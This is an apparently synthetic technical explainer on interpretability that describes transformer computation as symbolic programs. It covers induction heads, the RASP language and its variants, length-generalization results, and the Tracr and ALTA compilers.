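# Describing the internal computation of transformers as symbolic programs

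## What a transformer computes and what a program for it would be

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by passing arrays of numbers through a stack of similar layers. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the code that runs the layers, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the layers do. It does this through many small adjustments that improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the file of a finished model can see every weight, but the model is still hard to understand because the weights are numbers rather than written rules.

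Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how such networks produce their outputs. Some of its researchers want the answer as a program, meaning a text with named quantities and explicit instructions that a person can read and a computer can run. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likened the task to turning a compiled binary back into source code. But a trained transformer, unlike a binary, has no original source code, so a short program for it may not exist, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether one does.

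### From tokens to output scores

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each at a numbered position. GPT-3, the 2020 language model used as the running example in Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, and an embedding table assigns each of them a vector of 12,288 numbers. Attention by itself does not account for the order of the tokens, so the model also needs position information. Some designs, including GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's vector. Many newer ones rotate the queries and keys described below, so that attention depends on the distance between two positions.

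The vector at each position is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, that layer computes

$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \text{FF}(h').$$

Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and FF is the output of its feed-forward layer. Each component only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the components. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this sum as central to interpretability, because researchers can use it to split a result into the contributions of individual components.

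Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ by a dot product, converts the scores to weights, and sums the values in proportion:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

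Here $d$ is the length of the query. In GPT-3, $d$ is 128, and each of the 96 layers has 96 heads. The matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream. The condition $j \le i$ applies to models that generate text, where a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values and $W_O$ determine what information is passed on.

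The fraction on the left is the softmax function. Its weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head never reads from only one position, though it can come close. Scaled scores of 10, 0 and 0 put more than 99.9% of the weight on the first position, while scores of 1, 0 and 0 put only 58% there. An instruction such as "read from the previous token" is an almost perfect description of the first case but a bad one of the second.

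The feed-forward layer transforms each position separately:

$$\text{FF}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

In the original design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron, which takes the dot product of that row with the stream, applies $\sigma$, and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by the result. Each neuron's computation is simple, but GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons per layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account of attention alone leaves out most of the model.

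Layer normalization rescales the stream before it enters a component. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division complicates the algebra because the divisor changes with the input. Interpretability work often treats the divisor as a constant, an approximation that works for some models but not others.

To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

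### Why the numbers are hard to read

Individual entries of the residual stream vector need not mean anything, unlike the addresses in a computer's memory, which a programmer expects to hold something in particular. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it accordingly, the model would behave identically even though the numbers in the vector were different.

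Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, adds to the difficulty. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored more of them, along overlapping directions, when they were rarely active.

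Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, with two features that are each 0 or 1 and a single number to hold both:

- Store: $h = f_1 - f_2$
- Read back: $f_1 = \max(0, h)$ and $f_2 = \max(0, -h)$

The readout is correct unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and leave the same zero as an empty input. If each feature is on independently one time in a hundred, this happens once in ten thousand inputs, a small error rate for double the capacity. A purely linear readout does much worse, because it never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. When someone writes such a network out as a program, a named variable may have no coordinate of its own, and a rule that fits nearly every input may still miss the collisions that the network produces.

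It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis because such neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

### The induction head

Some mechanisms are legible all the same. The best known is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs whatever followed it. Given the string A B C A B, it predicts C. The mechanism needs two heads in successive layers:

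| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Previous token, written by the earlier head | none | A | B | C | A |

The earlier head, a previous-token head, copies each token one place to the right, so that position 3 holds its own token, C, and a record that B came before it. The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, B, and its keys encode the previous-token records. The query matches the key at position 3, so the head fetches the value there, which encodes C, and raises the output score of C.

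Elhage and colleagues found this pair in 2021 in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. To check their reading, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which word tends to follow which are useless on such text. A one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier head to write the record, and it relies instead on fixed associations between particular tokens. By contrast, they describe the two-layer model as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm".

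Larger models have such heads too, though the count depends on the criterion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to rank in the top 5% both for attending to the right position and for copying from it, and found seven among the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) used a fixed threshold on attention alone and counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

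### What makes a description a program

Written out as a program, induction takes three lines:

```
prev(i)  = token(i - 1)
match(i) = the latest j, up to i, where prev(j) equals token(i)
next(i)  = token(match(i))
```

Each line names a quantity and gives a rule for computing it. Anyone can run the program on a new string, and the same three lines work for five tokens or five thousand. The last two lines show how to write attention as code. One chooses the position to read, and the other retrieves what is there. RASP, a programming language modelled on attention, calls these operations select and aggregate.

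Other kinds of explanation lack one or more of these properties. A sentence such as "this head tracks repeated words" is not precise enough for a computer to execute. A circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour, can be run, but it usually holds for only one input template at one length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with string copying. The relevant token pair can appear anywhere in the input, so a circuit would need a connection from every position to the final prediction, while a program needs only one operation.

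Explicit rules are of little use if there are too many of them. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of one-layer models into tables where every number described a relation between two tokens, so the meaning of each entry was clear. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries. That is too many for a person to take in, and a program as long as the table would be no easier to understand.

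### Four routes from numbers to symbols

The most direct way to get a transformer with a known program is to write the program first. A compiler called Tracr can turn a program written in RASP into transformer weights that carry it out. Researchers can't learn what training produces from such a network, but they already know its mechanism, so they can use it to test interpretability methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use RASP programs to benchmark the faithfulness of these methods.

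Another approach is to train a network that is readable by design. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and makes each attention head of the basic type read from exactly one position, chosen by a learned rule. After training, the network can be converted to a Python program that computes the same function. One such network, trained on a small task with letters and numbers, learned the two-step induction mechanism.

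Decompiling starts from a transformer that had no such constraints. Huang and colleagues rewrite the whole network as an enormous program, then delete and simplify parts as long as doing so preserves the network's behaviour. They worked with small models, each trained on one formal task. They recovered the induction program from a model that copies strings that have no repeated tokens.

The remaining approach replaces single components with code, rather than the whole network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that predict a head's attention pattern from the input text. They then ran GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B with those functions replacing the attention patterns of some heads. This approach can be applied to models with billions of parameters, but it leaves the values, the feed-forward layers and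 the other heads as numbers.

### Faithfulness, and the gap between "could" and "does"

An extracted program is useful only if it is faithful to the model it describes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps inside the explanation match those inside the model.

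Behavioural faithfulness is the easier kind to measure. Huang and colleagues use match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model give the same answer at every relevant position, and accept a program at 90% or more. The measure needs many varied inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that agreement on a single input carries little information, because two quite different functions can happen to give the same output there.

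Even if a program's outputs match a network's on every input, the program may not describe how the network computes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies an input bit X into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Showing that either explanation differs from the network requires intervening on the nodes. If a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but the explanation that mentions only B still predicts that the output will equal X.

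Induction is similarly ambiguous. Models that store position vectors in the residual stream could instead find the earlier copy of the current token, fetch its position number, add one, and read the token at that position. This algorithm also gives C on A B C A B, and no list of inputs and outputs would distinguish it from the algorithm in the table. Overwriting the previous-token record at position 3 would distinguish them, because only the algorithm in the table depends on that record.

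Saying that a transformer could compute in a certain way is different from saying that a particular trained model does. A proof that the architecture can implement a program, or a compiler that produces the weights, establishes only the first claim. Training may produce other weights that give the same answers by a different method, or that give them only on inputs like those in the training data. Transformer Programs do run the code that Friedman and colleagues print, but they are a special kind of network, and their inner workings don't show what an ordinary transformer learns. For ordinary networks, the second claim has to rest on interventions, and how much it covers depends on what the researcher intervened on. When Hayes and colleagues replace a head's attention pattern with one computed by a Python function and the model still performs well, they have evidence about which positions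 that head needs to attend to. But the function works from the raw text, while the head works from queries and keys, so the replacement doesn't show how the head finds those positions.

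## RASP, a language modelled on attention

The operations select and aggregate come from RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) presented in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Computer scientists already used finite automata, machines that step between a fixed number of states, as a model of recurrent neural networks. They had no comparable model for transformers, and RASP was meant to provide one. A RASP programmer writes operations on whole sequences without setting any weights. The language leaves out operations that a transformer's layers cannot perform, such as a loop whose number of steps depends on the input.

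### The operations

Almost everything in RASP is a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Weiss and colleagues call such a function a sequence operation, or s-op. RASP has three built-in s-ops. On the input "abbc", `tokens` returns a, b, b, c, `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, and `length` returns 4, 4, 4, 4. Element-wise operations combine sequences one position at a time, so `indices + 1` returns 1, 2, 3, 4.

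A program needs select and aggregate to move information between positions. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as == or <. It returns a selector, a square table of true and false entries with a row for each query and a column for each key. Aggregate takes a selector and a sequence of values, and for each row it averages the values in the columns marked true. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison <, the three rows select the first one, two and three positions. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 with that selector gives 10, 15, 20. If a row selects a single position, aggregate passes that position's value on unchanged, so it can move letters as well as numbers.

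The last operation, selector_width, counts the true entries in each row.

| RASP | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | token and position information at the start of the residual stream |
| element-wise operation | feed-forward layer |
| select | the match of queries against keys in an attention head |
| aggregate | the head's weighted sum of values |
| selector_width | one or two heads, then a feed-forward layer |

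RASP idealizes both the attention and the feed-forward layers of a transformer. A selector represents hard attention, with equal weight on the selected positions and none elsewhere, which softmax can only approach. An element-wise operation may be any function, on the grounds that a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate nearly any function.

### Counting letters in "abbc"

A histogram program returns, at each position, how often that position's letter occurs in the input. It takes two lines:

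```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

On "abbc", the selector and its row counts are:

| Query | a | b | b | c | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 1, 2, 2, 1. An attention head computes averages, and the average of any number of ones is one, so it can't count matches by averaging ones. A transformer can still count them if the input begins with a special start token, written §, which every row selects in addition to its matches. The value is 1 at § and 0 everywhere else, so each b attends to §, b and b and gets an average of 1/3. A feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal, 3, and subtracts 1 for the start token, which leaves 2. For a, the average is 1/2 and the count is 1.

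If the input has no start token, the first letter can take its place, but that letter may itself be one of the matches, so a second head has to check whether it is. The histogram therefore needs one layer, with one head if there is a start token and two if there isn't.

### Reversing a string

Reversal needs two steps, because a position has to know how long the input is before it can work out where to read:

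```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

In the first line, every position attends equally to all four letters of "abbc". The average of 1, 0, 0, 0 is 1/4, and its reciprocal is the length, 4. The queries in the second line are therefore 3, 2, 1, 0. The query at position 0 matches the key 3, so position 0 copies c. Position 1 copies the second b in the same way, and the full output is "cbba".

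Each aggregate becomes an attention head, which has to be in a later layer than the heads that produce its inputs. The reversal program therefore needs two layers with one head each. The RASP software computes this layout but doesn't produce the weights (Tracr does, for part of the language). The layout gives an upper bound on the number of layers and heads a task requires, since a better program might need fewer.

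### Do trained transformers need what the programs need?

Weiss and colleagues tested these bounds on eight tasks. Four were reversal, sorting and the two versions of the histogram. The fifth, the double histogram, counts how many distinct letters appear as often as the current one, and the sixth lists letters from most to least frequent. The last two, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, use strings with one and two types of bracket, and the network has to label each prefix as balanced, unfinished or impossible to balance.

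For each task, they trained four transformers of the size given by the task's program, using 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on every task except the frequency list, where it reached 96.0%. The test sequences were no longer than the training ones, so these figures don't measure accuracy on longer inputs.

They then removed a head or a layer. In some runs they removed a layer but doubled the heads, to check that any loss came from the missing depth and not from the smaller total number of heads. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

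| Task | Size in program | Full size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, double heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Double histogram | 2 layers, 2 heads | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Most frequent | 3 layers, 2 heads | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 3 layers, 1 head | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – |
| Dyck-1 | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – |
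| Sort | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Histogram, no start token | 1 layer, 2 heads | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 |

Reversal collapses without its second layer, as the program would lead one to expect. The bracket tasks lose only a few points, which could mean that the smaller networks found a good approximation or that training failed to find an exact solution that exists. (The three-layer figure for Dyck-2 also relies on an operation that RASP does not have. In pure RASP the program takes four layers.)

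Sorting is the clear exception. For each token, the RASP program counts the smaller tokens to find the token's place in the output, then moves it there. The one-layer networks did just as well with nearly uniform attention. Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks had exploited the limited alphabet of 100 symbols. One head can count how often each symbol occurs in the input, and each position can then compute locally which symbol belongs there.

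In a last experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained one transformer each on the double histogram, sorting and the frequency list, adding a penalty for the squared difference between each head's attention and the pattern in the program. Token accuracy reached 99.9%, 99.0% and 99.9%, and the attention patterns came to look like the program's. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that follow these programs. Without the penalty, they recorded a full match between learned and programmed attention on only one of the eight tasks, the histogram with a start token. In the reversal network, the second layer matched the program, but the first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program attends evenly to all positions.

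### RASP-L, B-RASP and C-RASP

RASP makes some assumptions that standard transformers do not meet, and these matter for proofs. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) lists three: perfectly even attention over an exact set, selectors built from any comparison rather than only from dot products, and feed-forward layers that can compute any computable function. Theorists have since defined stricter dialects.

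*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduces RASP-L, a variant of RASP meant to keep only what a transformer could plausibly learn from data. The L stands for "learnable". Each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, and all numbers are small bounded integers. A program may compare two indices or step to the next or previous one, but it may not do other arithmetic on them, because position vectors learned on inputs of length 20 may not support an operation such as halving an index at length 50. The reversal program above breaks this rule by subtracting an index from the length. RASP-L's only addition to RASP is aggregation by minimum or maximum.

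*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) defines B-RASP, or Boolean RASP, in which every value is true or false. An attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and reads one value there, or returns a default if no position does. Any B-RASP program can be translated into a transformer whose heads each read from a single position, and vice versa. B-RASP programs recognize exactly the star-free languages, a class of string patterns that includes "ab repeated any number of times" but not "an even number of a's in a row". They also cannot keep an unlimited count.

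C-RASP, or counting RASP, is almost the reverse. Yang and Chiang allow a program to count the earlier positions where some condition holds, to add, subtract and compare counts, and to combine the results logically. It has no operation for reading from one chosen position. This program checks whether brackets balance:

```
opens(i)    = number of j ≤ i where token(j) is "("
closes(i)   = number of j ≤ i where token(j) is ")"
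bad(i)      = closes(i) > opens(i)
bads(i)     = number of j ≤ i where bad(j)
balanced(i) = bads(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

A head that attends evenly can do the counting. It produces each count divided by the number of positions. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into an ordinary softmax transformer that works at any input length. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) shows that the depth to which a program nests its counts corresponds to the number of layers in the transformer. The bracket program counts something that depends on other counts, so it needs two layers. In experiments, the depth of nesting closely predicted how many layers a trained transformer needed.

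Two small tasks distinguish the dialects. The first, majority, is to decide whether a string has more a's than b's. C-RASP can do this by comparing two counts, but B-RASP cannot. The second is to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. This is a simple version of the flip-flop, a memory that holds the value most recently written to it. B-RASP can do this by reading the rightmost symbol that isn't e, but C-RASP cannot, because its counts don't identify the most recent event. In practice, transformers learn majority well but make persistent errors on flip-flops, so C-RASP is the better guide to what training produces on these two tasks.

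### The length-generalization conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjectured from observations like this that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those in its training data if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must solve the task, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

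They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four had short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. The models trained on these four tasks generalized to longer inputs. For instance, a model trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols copied 50 without error. They had no simple program for addition, parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) or copying with repeated symbols, and the models trained on these tasks failed on longer inputs. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

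The conjecture also helped them repair some of the failures. They placed a marker letter before each digit, so that a head could find the matching digit by its letter instead of by index arithmetic, and had the model write sums starting from the last digit. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through every digit. For parity, the model wrote the running result in a scratchpad after each 1, so each step needed only the one before it. But a scratchpad for the most-common-symbol task that looked natural and had no short program made generalization worse.

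Zhou and colleagues never fully formalized RASP-L, so they couldn't prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the idea precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using C-RASP with two additions. A program may test whether a position falls in a repeating pattern, such as every second position, and it may refer to nearby positions, such as the previous one. The second addition lets the language express an induction head.

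Their theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each context size $n$, the learner picks a transformer that is close to the simplest of those that reproduce the target function on every input up to length $n/2$. Simplicity covers the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly position alone drives attention between distant tokens. If a program in the extended C-RASP computes the target function, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length $n$ for all large enough $n$. The proof works because only finitely many algorithms stay below a given level of complexity. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long.

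They also proved that some tasks, such as copying arbitrary strings, fall outside the class. In the transformers that the theorem covers, the heads can only collect totals for a fixed number of groups of tokens. For an input of length $2N$, all the information about the first half that is available when processing the second therefore fits into a number of bits proportional to $\log N$, but copying $N$ arbitrary symbols takes about $N$ bits. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that one can still construct a transformer that copies strings of any fixed length, but no single solution works for every length.

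Experiments support the link between C-RASP programs and length generalization. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages (string patterns that a finite automaton can recognize), they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 but not on the four. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give an efficient procedure for deciding whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. They applied it to 125 languages, training models on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect for languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly for the others.

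The procedure distinguishes languages that look almost identical. The language of strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" is in C-RASP, but the language of strings made of "ab" and "aabb" is not, because it contains a flip-flop. Partway through a block, one a may still need a matching b, and the automaton must track whether a second a is allowed. Reading "ba" always leaves it in the state where a second a is allowed, and reading "baab" always leaves it in the state where it isn't, so the answer depends on which of the two came last.

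These results are for the best successful run on each language, with a model size that the researchers chose for its accuracy on the longest inputs. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing because even the best run failed, but a typical run on a language inside C-RASP may do worse than the reported figures.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem guarantees success beyond some training length but doesn't specify that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs of depth two. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether two programs always agree by testing them up to that length. But a C-RASP program can encode a polynomial equation so that the program accepts some string exactly when the equation has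 a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a solution exists. If the attention computation also has fixed precision, as it does on real hardware, a length exponential in the size of the program is sufficient, and some programs need strings that long.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) also accounted for the number of training strings in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. For fixed-precision transformers, their bound gives no guarantee if the training strings are shorter than a certain length $C$, however many there are. At length $C$, the guarantee requires on the order of $s^C$ random strings from an alphabet of $s$ symbols, because so few of them distinguish a correct algorithm from an incorrect one. Slightly longer strings do so far more often, so making the strings longer can be exponentially more efficient than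 adding more of them.

All of these guarantees are for learners simpler than real training. The idealized learner of Huang, Yang and colleagues fits all short inputs perfectly. C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), has a similar guarantee. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), it allows the vocabulary to grow with the input, again under an idealized learner. Both guarantees cover models with learned position vectors or none, but not the rotary encodings of many newer models. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, bound the number of examples needed to learn a C-RASP program, but their learner draws random weights until some happen to fit the data.

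When a task has no RASP-L program, one can change the format of the task, as scratchpads and marker letters do, or change the network. RASP-L has no loops because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better generalization on copying, parity and addition from a model that repeats the same layers more often on harder problems.

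### A program for the task need not be the network's program

Counting letters, like induction, has more than one correct program. On "§abbc", a network could also attend evenly to all five positions, which gives b a share of 2/5 and §, a and c shares of 1/5 each. A feed-forward layer at each position could then divide the share of that position's letter by the share of §, which again gives 1, 2, 2, 1. For a fixed alphabet this works at every length, and like the first program it takes one layer and one head. But each b now attends to every position, rather than only to § and the b's. The one-layer sorting networks of Weiss and colleagues appear to have used this second kind of tally, although the RASP program for sorting was correct.

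Both such programs succeed on longer inputs, so a model's success there doesn't show which one it implements. Zhou and colleagues therefore call their conjecture "phenomenological". They use it to predict which tasks a transformer will learn, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. They found some evidence, though, that their models for the counting task carry out the expected algorithm. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by decompiling small models that generalize to longer inputs into programs in D-RASP, another dialect of RASP.

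## Compiling programs into transformer weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented the compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. Their running example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx", the variables take these values:

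| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected by `prevs` | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### How Tracr builds the network

Tracr first traces the program into a graph that records which operations use which results. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`. The compiler then works through the graph and lists the values each variable could take. The lists are finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length. With two letters and three positions, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

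Each variable then gets its own part of the residual stream. A categorical variable, such as a letter, takes up one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable is stored directly in a single dimension. Tracr reserves these dimensions for the variable throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it. The compiled example has 14 dimensions: six for the token symbols (a, b, c, x, a start token and a padding token), five for positions, one that always holds 1, and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Since every dimension has a name, a researcher can read the program's variables from the residual stream after each layer.

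Tracr translates each operation separately. An element-wise operation such as `is_x` becomes a feed-forward block. If the input is categorical, the block works as a lookup table. If it is numerical, the first set of weights sorts the number into one of several narrow ranges, and the second set maps each range to an output.

Tracr compiles a select operation into the query and key weights of an attention head. A pair of positions scores 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the start token usually scores 1/2. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so after the softmax the selected positions share almost all the attention equally. If a row selects nothing, the start token receives almost all of it. For counting, Tracr gives the start token the same score as a selected position, which produces the averages of the form 1/(count + 1) in the histogram program. The aggregate operation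 becomes the head's value and output weights. In the example, these weights read `is_x` from the selected positions and write the average into the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. A block has to come after every block whose result it uses, and attention and feed-forward parts have to alternate. The example needs a feed-forward block and then an attention head, but a transformer layer starts with attention. The compiled network therefore has two layers, in which the first attention part and the last feed-forward part do nothing. The layout is always correct, but it sometimes has more layers than necessary because Tracr uses simple heuristics.

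### Programs that Tracr cannot compile

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP work, but they had to rewrite some of them. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "or", for instance to select positions that hold the same letter or come earlier. An attention head can't do this by adding the two sets of scores, because positions that satisfy one condition score 1 and positions that satisfy both score 2. After multiplication by 100, the positions that score 2 take nearly all the attention. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights fixes this, except for very limited kinds of selector. The programmer can instead combine the variables into a single variable whose values are pairs, but that variable needs a dimension for every combination of values.

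Tracr is also limited by the type of transformer it targets, which has no layer normalization and outputs a definite answer, whereas a language model outputs a probability for each token. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that Tracr relies on bias terms and absolute position vectors, which many current models lack. Rounding errors also cause problems on long inputs. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*, a blog post about building a transformer that computes a cryptographic hash, reports that these errors made ones and zeros indistinguishable beyond about 400 positions. The hash works on blocks of 512 bits, so the post sets the weights by hand instead.

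### Squeezing the variables together

A compiled network has no superposition, because every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues introduced some by force. They trained a single matrix $W$ that maps the original $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. Every component writes to the smaller stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$, while all the compiled weights stay as they were. The training loss was

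$$L = L_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_i(x)\big)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ measures the error in the final answer, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and the compressed network. The second term penalizes the compressed network for departing from the program's intermediate values.

The network for `frac_prevs` shrank from 14 dimensions to six without losing accuracy. With eight dimensions, $W$ mostly kept separate directions for `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for "x". It dropped the dimensions for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need. The position variables overlapped, as the toy models of superposition would suggest for variables that are active one at a time. `is_x` and the input dimension for "x" also shared part of their space, an effect those toy models had not covered, apparently because they carry almost the same information.

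For a program that sorts distinct numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled network's was only about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's place in the sorted output. The compiled network stores the place as one of several categories, whereas the compressed network seems to store it as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though training had changed only $W$ and the loss had rewarded agreement at every layer.

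### ALTA: loops and rules

RASP has no loops, and a Tracr network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that allow loops. ALTA programs compile to transformers whose layers all have the same weights, so each additional layer is another pass through the loop. A program can also name a variable that marks when the work is finished, so that the number of passes depends on the input.

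ALTA also avoids the large lookup tables that Tracr needs for functions of several variables. Suppose a feed-forward layer has to check whether a string of $N$ letters is one of $V$ known words. With an alphabet of $K$ letters, a full table has $K^N$ entries, but $V$ rules are enough. ALTA stores the function as such a list of rules, each with some conditions and one change to make when they all hold. (PSL, a language of production rules, also compiles to a transformer, though one without feed-forward layers.)

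The simplest example computes parity, which had no short program in RASP-L. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position starts as done. Every layer then carries out these steps:

```
fetch parity_left and done_left from the position on the left
if done = 0 and done_left = 1:
    parity = parity xor parity_left
    done = 1
```

On the input 1, 0, 1, the second position finishes in the first pass and the third position in the second pass. The result is 1, 1, 0, and its last entry is the parity of the whole string.

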